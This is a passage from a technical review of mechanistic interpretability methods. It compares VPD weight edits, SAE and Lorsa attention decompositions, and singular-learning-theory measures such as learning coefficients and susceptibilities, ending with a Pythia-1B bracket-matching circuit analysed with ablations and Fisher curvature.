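| 10 examples | LoRA better than the manual edit | Manual edit better |
| 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when there are few examples. It needs no training examples, but it depends on VPD's long training run. The team also used the chosen subcomponent to select the examples for LoRA, so LoRA benefited from VPD too. For emoticons, a simple text search could probably have found enough examples. The edit would be more valuable for a behaviour that is hard to find by searching text.

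The team say that "the example is cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also expect better edits are possible. They used the first interpretable technique they tried, which ignores the effect of the fourth layer on the altered output.

The experiment does not compare VPD's edit with one based on an activation dictionary. Suppose an SAE trained on the activations of the MLP's neurons has a feature for emoticons, with encoder vector a. Researchers could also make a permanent rank-one edit by adding a multiple of eaᵀ to the same weight matrix. This edit might have larger side effects because it would lack the threshold that normally keeps the SAE feature off, but VPD's edit has no threshold either. The experiment shows that a weight-based method can guide an edit, but not that it does so better than an SAE.

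### Activation-based work on attention

Researchers had also tried to decompose attention with activation dictionaries before VPD. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains SAEs on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer. Before the nonlinear step, a feature's strength is a sum of contributions from the heads plus a constant, so a feature can depend on several heads, and researchers can see how much each one contributed. The method holds the attention patterns fixed when tracing a feature back to earlier features, so it can identify what the heads moved and from which tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens.

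*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) poses the strongest challenge to Goodfire's claim of novelty. Its method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with a much wider and sparser one, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each new head writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. About 25% of the new heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads. One of these responds to "you" in a repeated phrase, and its behaviour is split almost equally between two original heads.

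Lorsa appeared a year before VPD, and the VPD paper doesn't cite it. Lorsa contradicts the claim that no method could automatically identify attention computations spanning several heads. He et al. also applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one VPD decomposed, and found a family of heads for arithmetic. For "36+62=", one responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that satisfies all three conditions.

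Lorsa doesn't split the query and key computation into single directions. Each head writes in one dimension, but in Pythia-160M its queries and keys still have 64 dimensions, and groups of 64 heads share the same query and key weights. Performance dropped when the researchers used fewer query and key dimensions. They can relate the queries and keys to SAE features, but VPD gives a more detailed breakdown of the model's own query and key weights. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is also a replacement trained to imitate a layer, so it may not compute the output in the same way as the original layer.

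Some later work is still limited to single heads. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses SAE features to describe the inputs and outputs of individual attention heads. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended CLT attribution graphs to attention layers in 2025, but did not find a way to split those layers into units that can span heads.

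The algebra behind VPD's pairs also applies to SAEs, however. An SAE expresses the residual stream as a sum of features plus error and constant terms, so an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, connected by the head's weights, plus contributions from the other terms. Researchers could then check whether the same pair of features has a similar effect in several heads. For "it is" and "there is", an SAE with features for the relevant words might well lead to the same explanation as VPD.

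The previous-token pair would be easier to miss. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages features that are active at almost every token, so a nearly constant signal may end up in the decoder's constant vector, where a researcher looking only at features won't see it. Including the constant vector in the sum over pairs would probably expose it. If so, VPD found something that a standard feature analysis would overlook but a dictionary could still capture.

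Ablating whole heads would have given a coarser answer. He and colleagues note that earlier researchers showed that removing induction heads severely impairs a model's ability to continue repeated sequences. A layer with six heads has only 63 possible groups to remove, so one could test every group for a shared role, but this wouldn't reveal that a single query direction affects several heads. Subtracting that direction's contribution from every query can test for this, and removing VPD's subcomponent does exactly that. The researcher would need to know the direction first, which VPD supplied here.

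## Learning coefficients and susceptibilities as sources of new findings

Researchers use LLCs and susceptibilities to decide where to look for a mechanism, and have claimed several discoveries this way. Unlike parameter decomposition, these measures don't break a network into parts.

Most of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation. Four of its papers study the same small transformer, a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained to predict text from the Pile. Their findings therefore support each other less than findings from four different models would.

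### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated this transformer's LLC throughout training. Their motivation was a formula from SLT. With n data points, Bayesian learning favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n,

where λ is the LLC. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 10, and another has an LLC of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The second becomes the better choice once 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, at about n = 43,000. At that point learning should switch from the first solution to the second, and the LLC should jump.

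Transformers don't learn by Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an analogy. They smoothed the LLC curve, looked for places where it was nearly flat, and used these as boundaries between stages. They then looked for changes in the transformer during each stage:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | It learns common longer sequences, and information about token positions becomes useful |
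| 3 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 4 | Induction heads develop, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| 5 | Training converges |

The model forms the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in stages 3 and 4. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the". A previous-token head has recorded, at the position of "cat", that the token before it was "the". An induction head uses this record to find "cat" and predict it again.

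Researchers had described induction circuits by 2022, and Hoogland and colleagues detected this one from attention patterns and predictions. So the LLC didn't reveal a new mechanism, but it did indicate when the model was changing, without anyone having to specify what kind of change to look for.

The evidence for that benefit is moderate. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in other training runs. In a second small transformer, trained on linear regression problems, the LLC showed clear boundaries that statistics based on the loss's second derivatives did not. But the team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. A network changes in so many ways early in training that other boundaries might also have coincided with changes. The theory also defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is unlikely to have reached one in the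 middle of training.

### Restricting the LLC to one head or one kind of text

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates LLCs for individual heads by letting the sampler move only one head's weights. The method can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. The paper calls the results refined LLCs.

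They tracked each head's LLC through training and grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means. They had used attention patterns to find the heads that attend to the previous token and those that attend to the current token, and had identified the induction heads separately. Ablating the remaining heads mainly made the model worse at predicting multigrams, which are common short sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. In the second layer, heads with higher LLCs also tended to have memorised more multigrams. This is good evidence that the LLC reflects what a head does, but they had identified the types of head using attention patterns and ablations, not the LLC.

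The result for code is closer to a discovery. By the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and checked which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC, these more often involved punctuation and special characters, as expected.

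Here the hypothesis came from the LLC, and ablation supported it. A researcher could also have found the difference with ablation alone, by removing each induction head in turn and comparing how much worse the model did on code. With either method, someone has to think of testing the heads on code.

Wang and colleagues also claim to have discovered a circuit for multigrams. A single attention head can predict some simple three-token multigrams, but longer ones may require heads in both layers to work together. The researchers suspected that this cooperation would displace some of what the heads had learned about simple multigrams. To test this, they generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can't combine heads across layers, and estimated each head's LLC on that text.

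Early in training, the LLCs on this text resembled those on ordinary text, but they began to diverge around stage 3. The LLCs of the first layer's multigram heads fell, while those of the second layer's heads at first rose. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the two layers starting to work together on harder multigrams, and say that other interpretability techniques provide evidence for this circuit.

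On its own, the change in LLCs is weak evidence for a circuit. It suggests that the simple multigrams constrain the first-layer heads less than before, but that could also happen if the second layer had taken over predicting the simple multigrams without cooperating with the first. Joint ablations could help distinguish these explanations. If a first-layer head contributes to a prediction only through a particular second-layer head, ablating the first-layer head should do no further harm once the second-layer head is gone. There are only 64 pairs of heads to test, so ablation could probably have found this circuit too, but the LLCs gave researchers a reason to run those tests on multigrams.

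### Susceptibilities and the induction circuit

To learn what a head does from refined LLCs, researchers have to choose the right text in advance. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which can score a head on every token separately. For a component C, the per-token susceptibility of token y after context x is

χ = −Cov( L(w) − L(w₀), ℓ(w) − L(w) ).

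Here w₀ is the trained network, and w is a nearby setting drawn by the sampler, with only C's weights changed. L is the average loss over all text, and ℓ is the loss on predicting y after x. The first quantity is how much changing C harms the model's predictions overall. The second is how much worse the model predicts this token than tokens in general. If the two tend to rise together, the covariance is positive and the minus sign makes the susceptibility negative.

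Suppose three draws raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and in the same draws the loss on "cat" exceeds the average loss by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The covariance is about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is about −0.0013. The draws that raise the average loss most also raise the loss on "cat" most, which suggests that the component helps the model predict "cat". A positive susceptibility suggests that the component makes that prediction worse.

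Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is also the rate at which the average damage over the draws would change if this token were given slightly more weight in the data. The extra weight would change the average by changing the probability of each setting that the sampler can draw. The susceptibility is therefore closely related to the rate of change of the component's refined LLC, but researchers can estimate it without retraining the model or sampling again for each token.

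Baker and colleagues scored 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions and emails. They used PCA on each layer's scores to find the main ways tokens differ. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head, and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head had one sign, and all the other heads had the opposite sign. Random signs would match the known circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The same split appeared in four models trained from different random starting points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

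However, these five heads were already known from their attention patterns, and ablation had shown that the other six heads in the second layer mainly predict multigrams. The third component related to closing brackets. Its main heads included three that ablation had linked to bracket matching, but the correspondence was looser.

The uniform first component may come partly from how Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance. They average the second quantity over draws in which all the network's weights move, instead of draws in which only one head's weights move. This average is the same for every head and enters each head's score multiplied by a number that depends only on the head. Before PCA, they rescale each head's scores to have the same spread, which removes most of the differences in that number between heads. The shared term could therefore make the heads look more alike than they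 are, but it wouldn't explain why the second component separates the induction circuit.

The more novel claim is that the heads outside the circuit suppress repeated sequences. Researchers had used activations to find suppressing heads in other models, so the idea is plausible. But Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between their measure and earlier work that identifies suppression from a neuron's direct effect on the output.

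They also compared susceptibilities with the change in each token's loss after zeroing a head, and found a negligible correlation for two heads and two datasets. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation doesn't. It could also mean that individual scores are noisy, or that they measure something largely unrelated to what the head contributes to a prediction. The recovery of the induction circuit is evidence against pure noise, but neither head in this comparison belongs to that circuit. The ablation results therefore support the grouping of heads more than the score of any single token.

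### The spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to look for structures that nobody had described. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers plotted these at several points in training using UMAP, which reduces data to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

The known induction circuit was visible again. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads form, tokens that continue repeated sequences moved away from the others, and the second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This encouraged the researchers to treat other large changes in the picture as possible signs of new mechanisms.

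The most obvious of these involved spaces and newlines. By step 9,000, a group of them had separated from the main body of tokens, and by the end of training the group had rejoined it as a "spacing fin". The fin consists mostly of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. On average, tokens further out on the fin have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The heads' average susceptibilities also vary with the number of preceding spaces, so the pattern doesn't depend only on UMAP.

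The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain how. Their evidence for the fin comes from susceptibilities, not from ablations, probes or dictionaries.

It also doesn't show that the model counts. A long run of spaces makes another space more likely, and a model could learn this without keeping a count. For example, a head that attended equally to the last 20 tokens would measure the fraction of them that are spaces. It could distinguish a run of three from a run of 15, but not a run of 30 from a run of 40. A better test would use code in which a line must match the previous line's indentation. If ablating certain heads made the model end the run at the wrong place, but did little harm elsewhere, the case for counting would be much stronger.

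Other methods might well have found the fin. An SAE could have features for long runs of spaces, and a probe could test whether the activations encode the number of preceding spaces. A successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses this number, because Ji and colleagues recovered the number of open brackets from an untrained network. The fin is a new observation, but there is no evidence that activation-based methods couldn't have found it.

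The researchers point out that it may also depend on how the model divides text into tokens. This transformer has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often gives each space its own token. Pythia models have single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Spectroscopy*), so they would have less need to count.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a slightly larger language model, and compared the results with SAE features. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total, and computed 32 susceptibilities for each token. They connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, then searched for groups with few connections to the rest of the graph. This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens, which together contain about 64% of all the tokens.

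Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks for emphasis, and an opening parenthesis in f(x) is separate from one in a list of options. Other clusters combine different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

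Their theory explains why such clusters should form. It treats the data as a combination of patterns, such as the tendency of some sentences to be followed by a capitalised word and others by a newline. Apart from a constant, a token's susceptibilities are a sum over patterns of

(how far the pattern accounts for this token) × (how strongly the model responds to the pattern).

The first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the model. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, the pattern drops out of the sum. SAE training has no such filter, so in theory susceptibilities should be less likely than SAE features to pick up structure in the data that is irrelevant to the model. *Patterning* (2026) uses the relationship in reverse, to look for changes to the training data that would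 alter a model's structure.

Gordon and colleagues checked whether the shape of the loss matters by replacing the sampler with plain random noise, which ignores the loss:

| Measure | Sampler guided by the loss | Plain noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Share of all tokens in a cluster | about 64% | about 21% |
| Variance explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |
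| Opening and closing quotation marks in separate clusters | Yes | No |

The sampler clearly did better, though different noise levels might narrow the gap. This supports using the loss's geometry but doesn't show that the geometry is better than activations. Earlier researchers had found interpretable groups of words by clustering the activations of BERT, another language model. Clustering Pythia-14M's activations on the same 780,000 tokens would have been a more direct test.

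### What the 50.8% match with SAE features means

Of the 510 susceptibility clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE feature. The matching procedure doesn't justify concluding that the other 251 are patterns that dictionaries miss.

No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used SAEs from three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and ran Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each one. A feature matched the cluster if, on at least 80% of the examples, its activation on the clustered token was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% of its activations in that stretch of text.

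They also tested each matched feature on examples from other clusters, where it usually passed less than 5% of the time. For a cluster of opening parentheses after function names, for instance, the best feature passed on 93.3% of the cluster's own examples and 4.3% of examples from other clusters. But the paper doesn't give a chance rate for the main result, which would be the number of matches from 510 groups formed in some simpler way.

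For completely random groups, the rate would be close to zero. A feature can pass at only about a tenth of the positions in a text, because its activation must be in the top 10%. The probability of it passing on at least 24 of 30 unrelated examples is below one in a billion billion, so even a search through 98,304 features would almost never find a match.

A match between an SAE feature and a cluster is harder to interpret when the cluster's tokens are all identical. A susceptibility describes how the model predicts a token from the text before it, but the SAE features in this comparison come from activations computed after the model has read the token. A feature that responds to every opening parenthesis could therefore match a cluster of parentheses in function calls, even if it had nothing to do with functions. Testing the feature on other clusters wouldn't reveal this, since most of them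 contain different tokens.

This could affect many of the matches, because the average cluster has about the same entropy as an even mixture of two to four tokens. A better control would use the same token from different clusters. If a feature passed the test for asterisks used in multiplication but not for asterisks used for emphasis, the match between the SAE and the susceptibilities would reflect more than token identity.

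The comparison also measures only how many clusters have a matching SAE feature, not how many features have a matching cluster. The 259 matches involve at most 0.3% of the SAE features. Many of the other features may be inactive or nearly duplicate each other, but the result gives no reason to think that the clusters cover most of what the dictionaries contain. Each token belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several SAE features.

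The unmatched clusters are probably not all noise. Most of the 30 randomly chosen clusters were coherent, although the paper doesn't report separate figures for matched and unmatched ones. Clusters from Pythia-14M also tend to stay together in the susceptibilities of larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, although searching for clusters from scratch in those models finds fewer of them. Clusters of identical tokens might stay together just because the tokens are identical, which weakens this evidence.

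A more likely explanation for many of the unmatched clusters is the requirement that a single feature cover 80% of the examples. One cluster contains 7,071 prepositions, including "to", "on", "by" and "in". Suppose a cluster consisted of these four words in equal numbers, and an SAE had a separate feature for each. Each feature would cover only 25% of the examples, so the cluster would have no match, even though the four features together would cover all of them. Feature splitting makes this more likely in large dictionaries. Other clusters might lack a match because Pythia-70M represents the pattern differently from Pythia-14M.

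Some of the unmatched clusters could still contain structure that dictionaries miss. To test this, researchers could train SAEs on Pythia-14M and try to predict membership in each cluster from all the features together. Any clusters they couldn't predict would be worth studying.

Gordon and colleagues present the match rate as evidence that the two methods agree, and warn against overinterpreting it. They also acknowledge that their clusters closely resemble features SAEs had found in a one-layer model. One of their more striking results is a set of linked clusters for the successive parts of an HTML tag, but researchers using SAEs had described a very similar network in 2023.

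### Learning coefficients of individual features

One can also estimate an LLC for a feature itself, instead of comparing clusters with features. Two researchers did this in an exploratory study of GPT-2 small. They tested whether an LLC could distinguish 500 SAE features from 500 random directions at the same point in the residual stream.

For each direction, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along it, setting values below a threshold to zero. They then let the sampler change the network's weights and used the squared change in this measurement as the loss. They call the resulting LLC a feature-targeted LLC. A high value means the weights can't change much without altering when, or how strongly, the feature is active.

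They also tried a second version, which measured how much the altered feature values changed the network's predictions, and several measures based on ablation. The table shows the average LLCs and the errors made by the best single cut-off for separating the two groups:

| Measure | SAE features | Random directions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC based on the feature's own value | 60.7 | 21.9 | 0.4% |
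| LLC based on the model's predictions | 52.7 | 47.8 | 8.5% |
| Effect of replacing the feature with its mean, on the 16 inputs that activate it most | – | – | 1% |

The first LLC separated the groups almost perfectly, but so did the best ablation measure. Out of 1,000 directions, the LLC got about four wrong and the ablation measure about ten, a difference too small to establish that the LLC is better. The researchers also chose the sampler's settings partly by whether the estimation curves seemed well behaved, so the method would still need to be shown to work with fixed settings on other layers and models.

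Random directions are also an easy comparison. A random direction mixes many features, so almost any sensible measure should distinguish it from one that an SAE has selected. A more informative comparison would use averages of several SAE features, which are closer to the directions the network uses but may not be meaningful units themselves.

The experiment took its features from an SAE and discovered none of its own, so its main value is as an independent check on the dictionary. The first LLC depends on the weights before the chosen layer, which produce the feature, while ablation measures the feature's effect on later layers. The correlation between the two was 0.47 across the SAE features. Features tightly constrained by the earlier weights therefore tend to matter more to the output, but each measure leaves much of the variation in the other unexplained.

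## Loss geometry compared with ablations in Pythia-1B

Most of the evidence on LLCs and susceptibilities comes from very small models, and the researchers often knew which heads mattered before they measured the geometry. Ji and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Pythia-1B. They identified a circuit using interventions alone, then measured the loss geometry around every head and MLP throughout training. If a component contributes more to a task, removing it should change the predictions more, and moving its weights should raise the loss faster. The two kinds of measurement should therefore agree, and where they don't, the geometry might provide information that the interventions miss.

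### A circuit for matching brackets

The task is to continue strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). A closing bracket is correct only if it matches the type of the last bracket still open. A simple algorithm keeps the unmatched brackets in a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it closes. This gives the stack's contents at every position, so the researchers can test whether the model represents and uses them.

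Pythia-1B is mediocre at the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually also legal at those positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues zeroed the output of each of the 144 components in turn. They also restored components one at a time to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Attention patterns, probes and more targeted interventions then gave them roles for 26 components:

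| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 2 to 6, and three heads in layers 2 and 3 |
| Read which type of bracket must close | Five heads in layers 8, 10 and 15 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 12 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of the last three layers |

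The second stage has the strongest support. The researchers fitted 24 directions that encode the stack and removed them from the outputs of the second-stage components. On new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends this kind of matched control on new data. It also recommends using a continuous measure of the effect and zeroing a head before the layer mixes its output with the others'. The UCLA ablations follow all three recommendations, at least for the stack.

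The circuit's boundary is less certain. In a similar test, the researchers took 11 heads and removed the directions that encode the answer. Seven of these heads seem to be outside the 26 in the circuit, so some components outside the circuit probably help with the task too.

### Four measures of the geometry

Ji and colleagues measured every component at all 154 public training checkpoints, a total of 22,176 combinations. They used the same strings for the geometry and the ablations, and measured damage in both as the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions. For the geometry, they limited how much a weight change could affect the predictions. For example, the KL divergence couldn't exceed 0.02, and accuracy couldn't change by more than two percentage points.

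Suppose we move a component's weights in a random direction by an amount r, measured relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Averaged over directions, the KL divergence rises by about

Ar² + Br⁴.

A, which the paper calls the Fisher trace, is half the trace of the Fisher matrix and adds up the curvature in every direction. B is the quartic coefficient, which describes the first departure from a parabola.

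The third measure comes from the LLC estimate. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate equals

½ × the sum over directions of sμ / (1 + sμ),

where μ is the curvature in a direction and s = τr². Here r is the typical size of the sampler's weight changes, and τ is the inverse temperature, which earlier formulas wrote as nβ. When s is small, the estimate is just s times A. When s is large, each direction with a curvature well above 1/s adds about ½, however steep it is, so the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues call this the large-temperature count, although a large τ means a low temperature.

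An invented component shows how the trace and the count can part ways:

| Constrained directions | Fisher trace A | Count at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, each with curvature 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| The same ten, each with curvature 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Twenty, each with curvature 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

The fourth measure, the gain Fisher, rescales a component's whole output by 1 + g instead of changing its weights. For small g, the KL divergence is about ½Fg², where F is the gain Fisher. Suppose that reducing the output by 5% gives a divergence of 0.0005. Then F is 0.4, and if the approximation still held at g = −1, zeroing the component would give a divergence of 0.2.

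### Which measures follow the ablations

For each component, the researchers compared the history of each geometric measure with the history of the ablation effect. They used rank correlations, after removing whatever the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could explain. "Levels" in the table compares the values at each checkpoint, and "changes" compares the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The figures are medians over components:

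| Measure | Levels | Changes | Changes, 26 circuit components | Changes, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

Most of the 0.51 agreement between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect isn't specific to that component. Pairing each trace with the median ablation effect across the model, instead of the component's own, still gave 0.50, and pairing it with that of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. For 82% of components, the trace agreed better with the component's own ablation history than with the typical mismatched one, so it contains some specific information. But the Fisher traces of different components mostly rise and fall together, so someone watching one head's trace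 would learn more about the model than about the head.

To see why, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They attributed 21% of the change in a component's Fisher trace to its own weights, 35% to earlier weights, which set its input, and 44% to the rest of the network, mostly later layers. The effect of later layers makes sense because the same weights matter more once those layers start using their output. Ablation effects also depend on the rest of the network, but these results mean that the geometry of a component's weights can change a lot while the weights themselves barely move.

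The gain Fisher follows the ablation effect almost perfectly. The match is specific to the component, since the correlation is only 0.12 when the gain Fisher is paired with the median ablation effect instead. After controlling for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no association with ablation (0.02 for levels and 0.07 for changes). The close match isn't very surprising, because shrinking an output slightly is a step towards zeroing it, but it shows that the gain Fisher is a good guide to how the full ablation effect changes over training.

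The idea also predates this line of work. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) attached a mask to each attention head and ranked heads for removal by how sensitive the model was to the mask. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) scored heads by the Fisher information of such masks, which is nearly the same quantity as the gain Fisher. The most accurate geometric measure in the study therefore draws little on SLT.

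The count is closer to what SLT is about, and its result is the most awkward. It tracked changes in ablation effect fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). The difference held for heads and MLPs separately. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, as in the second row of the invented example. This growth changes the trace but not the count.

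This suggests that tracking a known circuit's LLC is a poor way to follow its growth, though the correlation of 0.09 may understate how well it works. The correlations for every measure except the Fisher trace also control for the Fisher trace, so growth that both it and the LLC would detect doesn't contribute to the LLC's correlation.

### What remains beyond curvature

The main novelty claimed for SLT is that it handles losses that a quadratic approximates poorly. In Pythia-1B, a quadratic approximation was nearly sufficient. At r = 0.0125 and s = 10,000, the quartic term made up a median of 0.032% of the LLC estimate. This share is small partly because r is small, and r⁴ shrinks much faster than r². But even at r = 0.1, where most components still met the limits on changed predictions, the average loss exceeded its quadratic approximation by only 0.65%. So as long as the weight changes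 preserve the model's behaviour, the LLC estimate is a summary of the Fisher matrix.

The LLC can still be a more useful summary than the trace. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracked small networks that memorised their training data and only later learned to generalise. As they generalised, the LLC fell while the trace of the loss's second derivatives rose, so the networks seemed to have fewer but steeper constrained directions. The trace alone would have suggested that the networks were becoming more complex. However, Wang and colleagues found that the trace could also distinguish the types of head in their small transformer and detect some of its training stages, though it was sometimes harder to interpret than the refined LLC.

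Ji and colleagues found no plateau in the Pythia-1B count, although in theory the estimate should level off at the LLC as τ increases. The count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s up to a million, and faster beyond that. The curvatures run continuously from large to tiny, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

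Vaintrob makes a general version of this point in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. SLT's predictions assume that some directions are exactly free, but in real networks they may be only nearly free, and even a small imperfection makes the loss quadratic in the limit. Nearly free directions could still behave like free ones with realistic amounts of data, but he argues that this requires a clear gap between large and small effects, which networks often lack. He admires much of the experimental work, but thinks it measures how a network responds to noise at a given temperature rather than confirming SLT itself. The missing plateau fits his account. A count can still be useful for comparing components if everyone uses the same s.

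Standard SGLD doesn't measure this local geometry. The researchers tried the usual settings of a public LLC library on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints. The draws moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and every run ended with the model's predictions changed by more than the limits allowed. Most of the estimates were negative because the sampler had in effect fine-tuned the model on the test strings, which lowered the loss. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this left the data with almost no influence on the draws. However, these runs used plain SGLD, while Urdshals and colleagues used a version with adaptive step sizes for their Pythia estimates.

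Draws that move this far still reflect more than curvature. A third group of SGLD settings, whose draws also left the region, gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.50 with the quartic coefficient across training. But the quartic coefficient mostly follows a trend shared by all components, and provides little information about any one component's role.

The SGLD estimates correlated with how well a probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46 after the usual controls), and none of the local measures did. The correlation between changes in the two was only 0.02, so both may have just risen gradually during training, though the result could also be a sign of a representation forming that ablation had not detected.

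### Heads that share a role

Single ablations can miss components that back each other up, and the eight heads of the first layer are a striking example. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one fell when the researchers zeroed these heads:

| Training step | All eight zeroed together | Sum of eight single ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
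| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the original preference was 3.55, so the heads together supplied most of it. But removing them one at a time had almost no net effect. Most of this redundancy had disappeared by the end of training.

Measuring each head's geometry separately instead of ablating it doesn't solve the problem of backup heads. Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed KL effects of the single ablations, but only 0.03 with the joint effect in the table.

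A joint LLC estimate for the whole group might do better. In theory, it should be lower than the sum of the separate estimates if the heads constrain the same directions. For example, the loss (u + v)² has an LLC of ½ whether we vary one parameter or both. At the end of training, the joint estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum (3.90 against 4.14). But at step 32,000, when the ablations showed the most redundancy, the gap was only about 2% and could have been sampling noise, so a researcher using it to look for backup heads would have picked the wrong checkpoint.

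Ji and colleagues also examined pairs of components, where geometry has a better theoretical case. They give an example in which two components with gains a and b produce a loss of

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

The Fisher matrix at a = b = 0 is the same for every κ. But if we set both gains to −1, the loss is log cosh κ higher than the sum of the losses from setting each one to −1 alone. This excess is 0 for κ = 0 and about 1.3 for κ = 2. A higher-order measure of how the two gains interact can distinguish these cases, unlike the curvature at a = b = 0.

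To test such a measure, they changed the outputs of two components by up to 5% and isolated the part of the combined response that neither component could produce alone. They compared this with the extra effect of ablating both, for 43 pairs in the circuit and 43 similar control pairs. After controlling for the Fisher matrix, the median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for the controls. The difference is consistent, so the higher-order terms do contain some information about how components interact, but the signal is very weak. Ablating both components measures the interaction directly and takes one more run of the model than the two single ablations.

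### A check on ablation or a longer route to it

One can read these results as support for loss geometry. Ablation requires a replacement value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because nothing makes it a neutral state for the network. The gain Fisher stays close to the network's normal operation and still agrees with zero-ablation. This agreement suggests that the ablation results aren't just a product of pushing the network into an unusual state.

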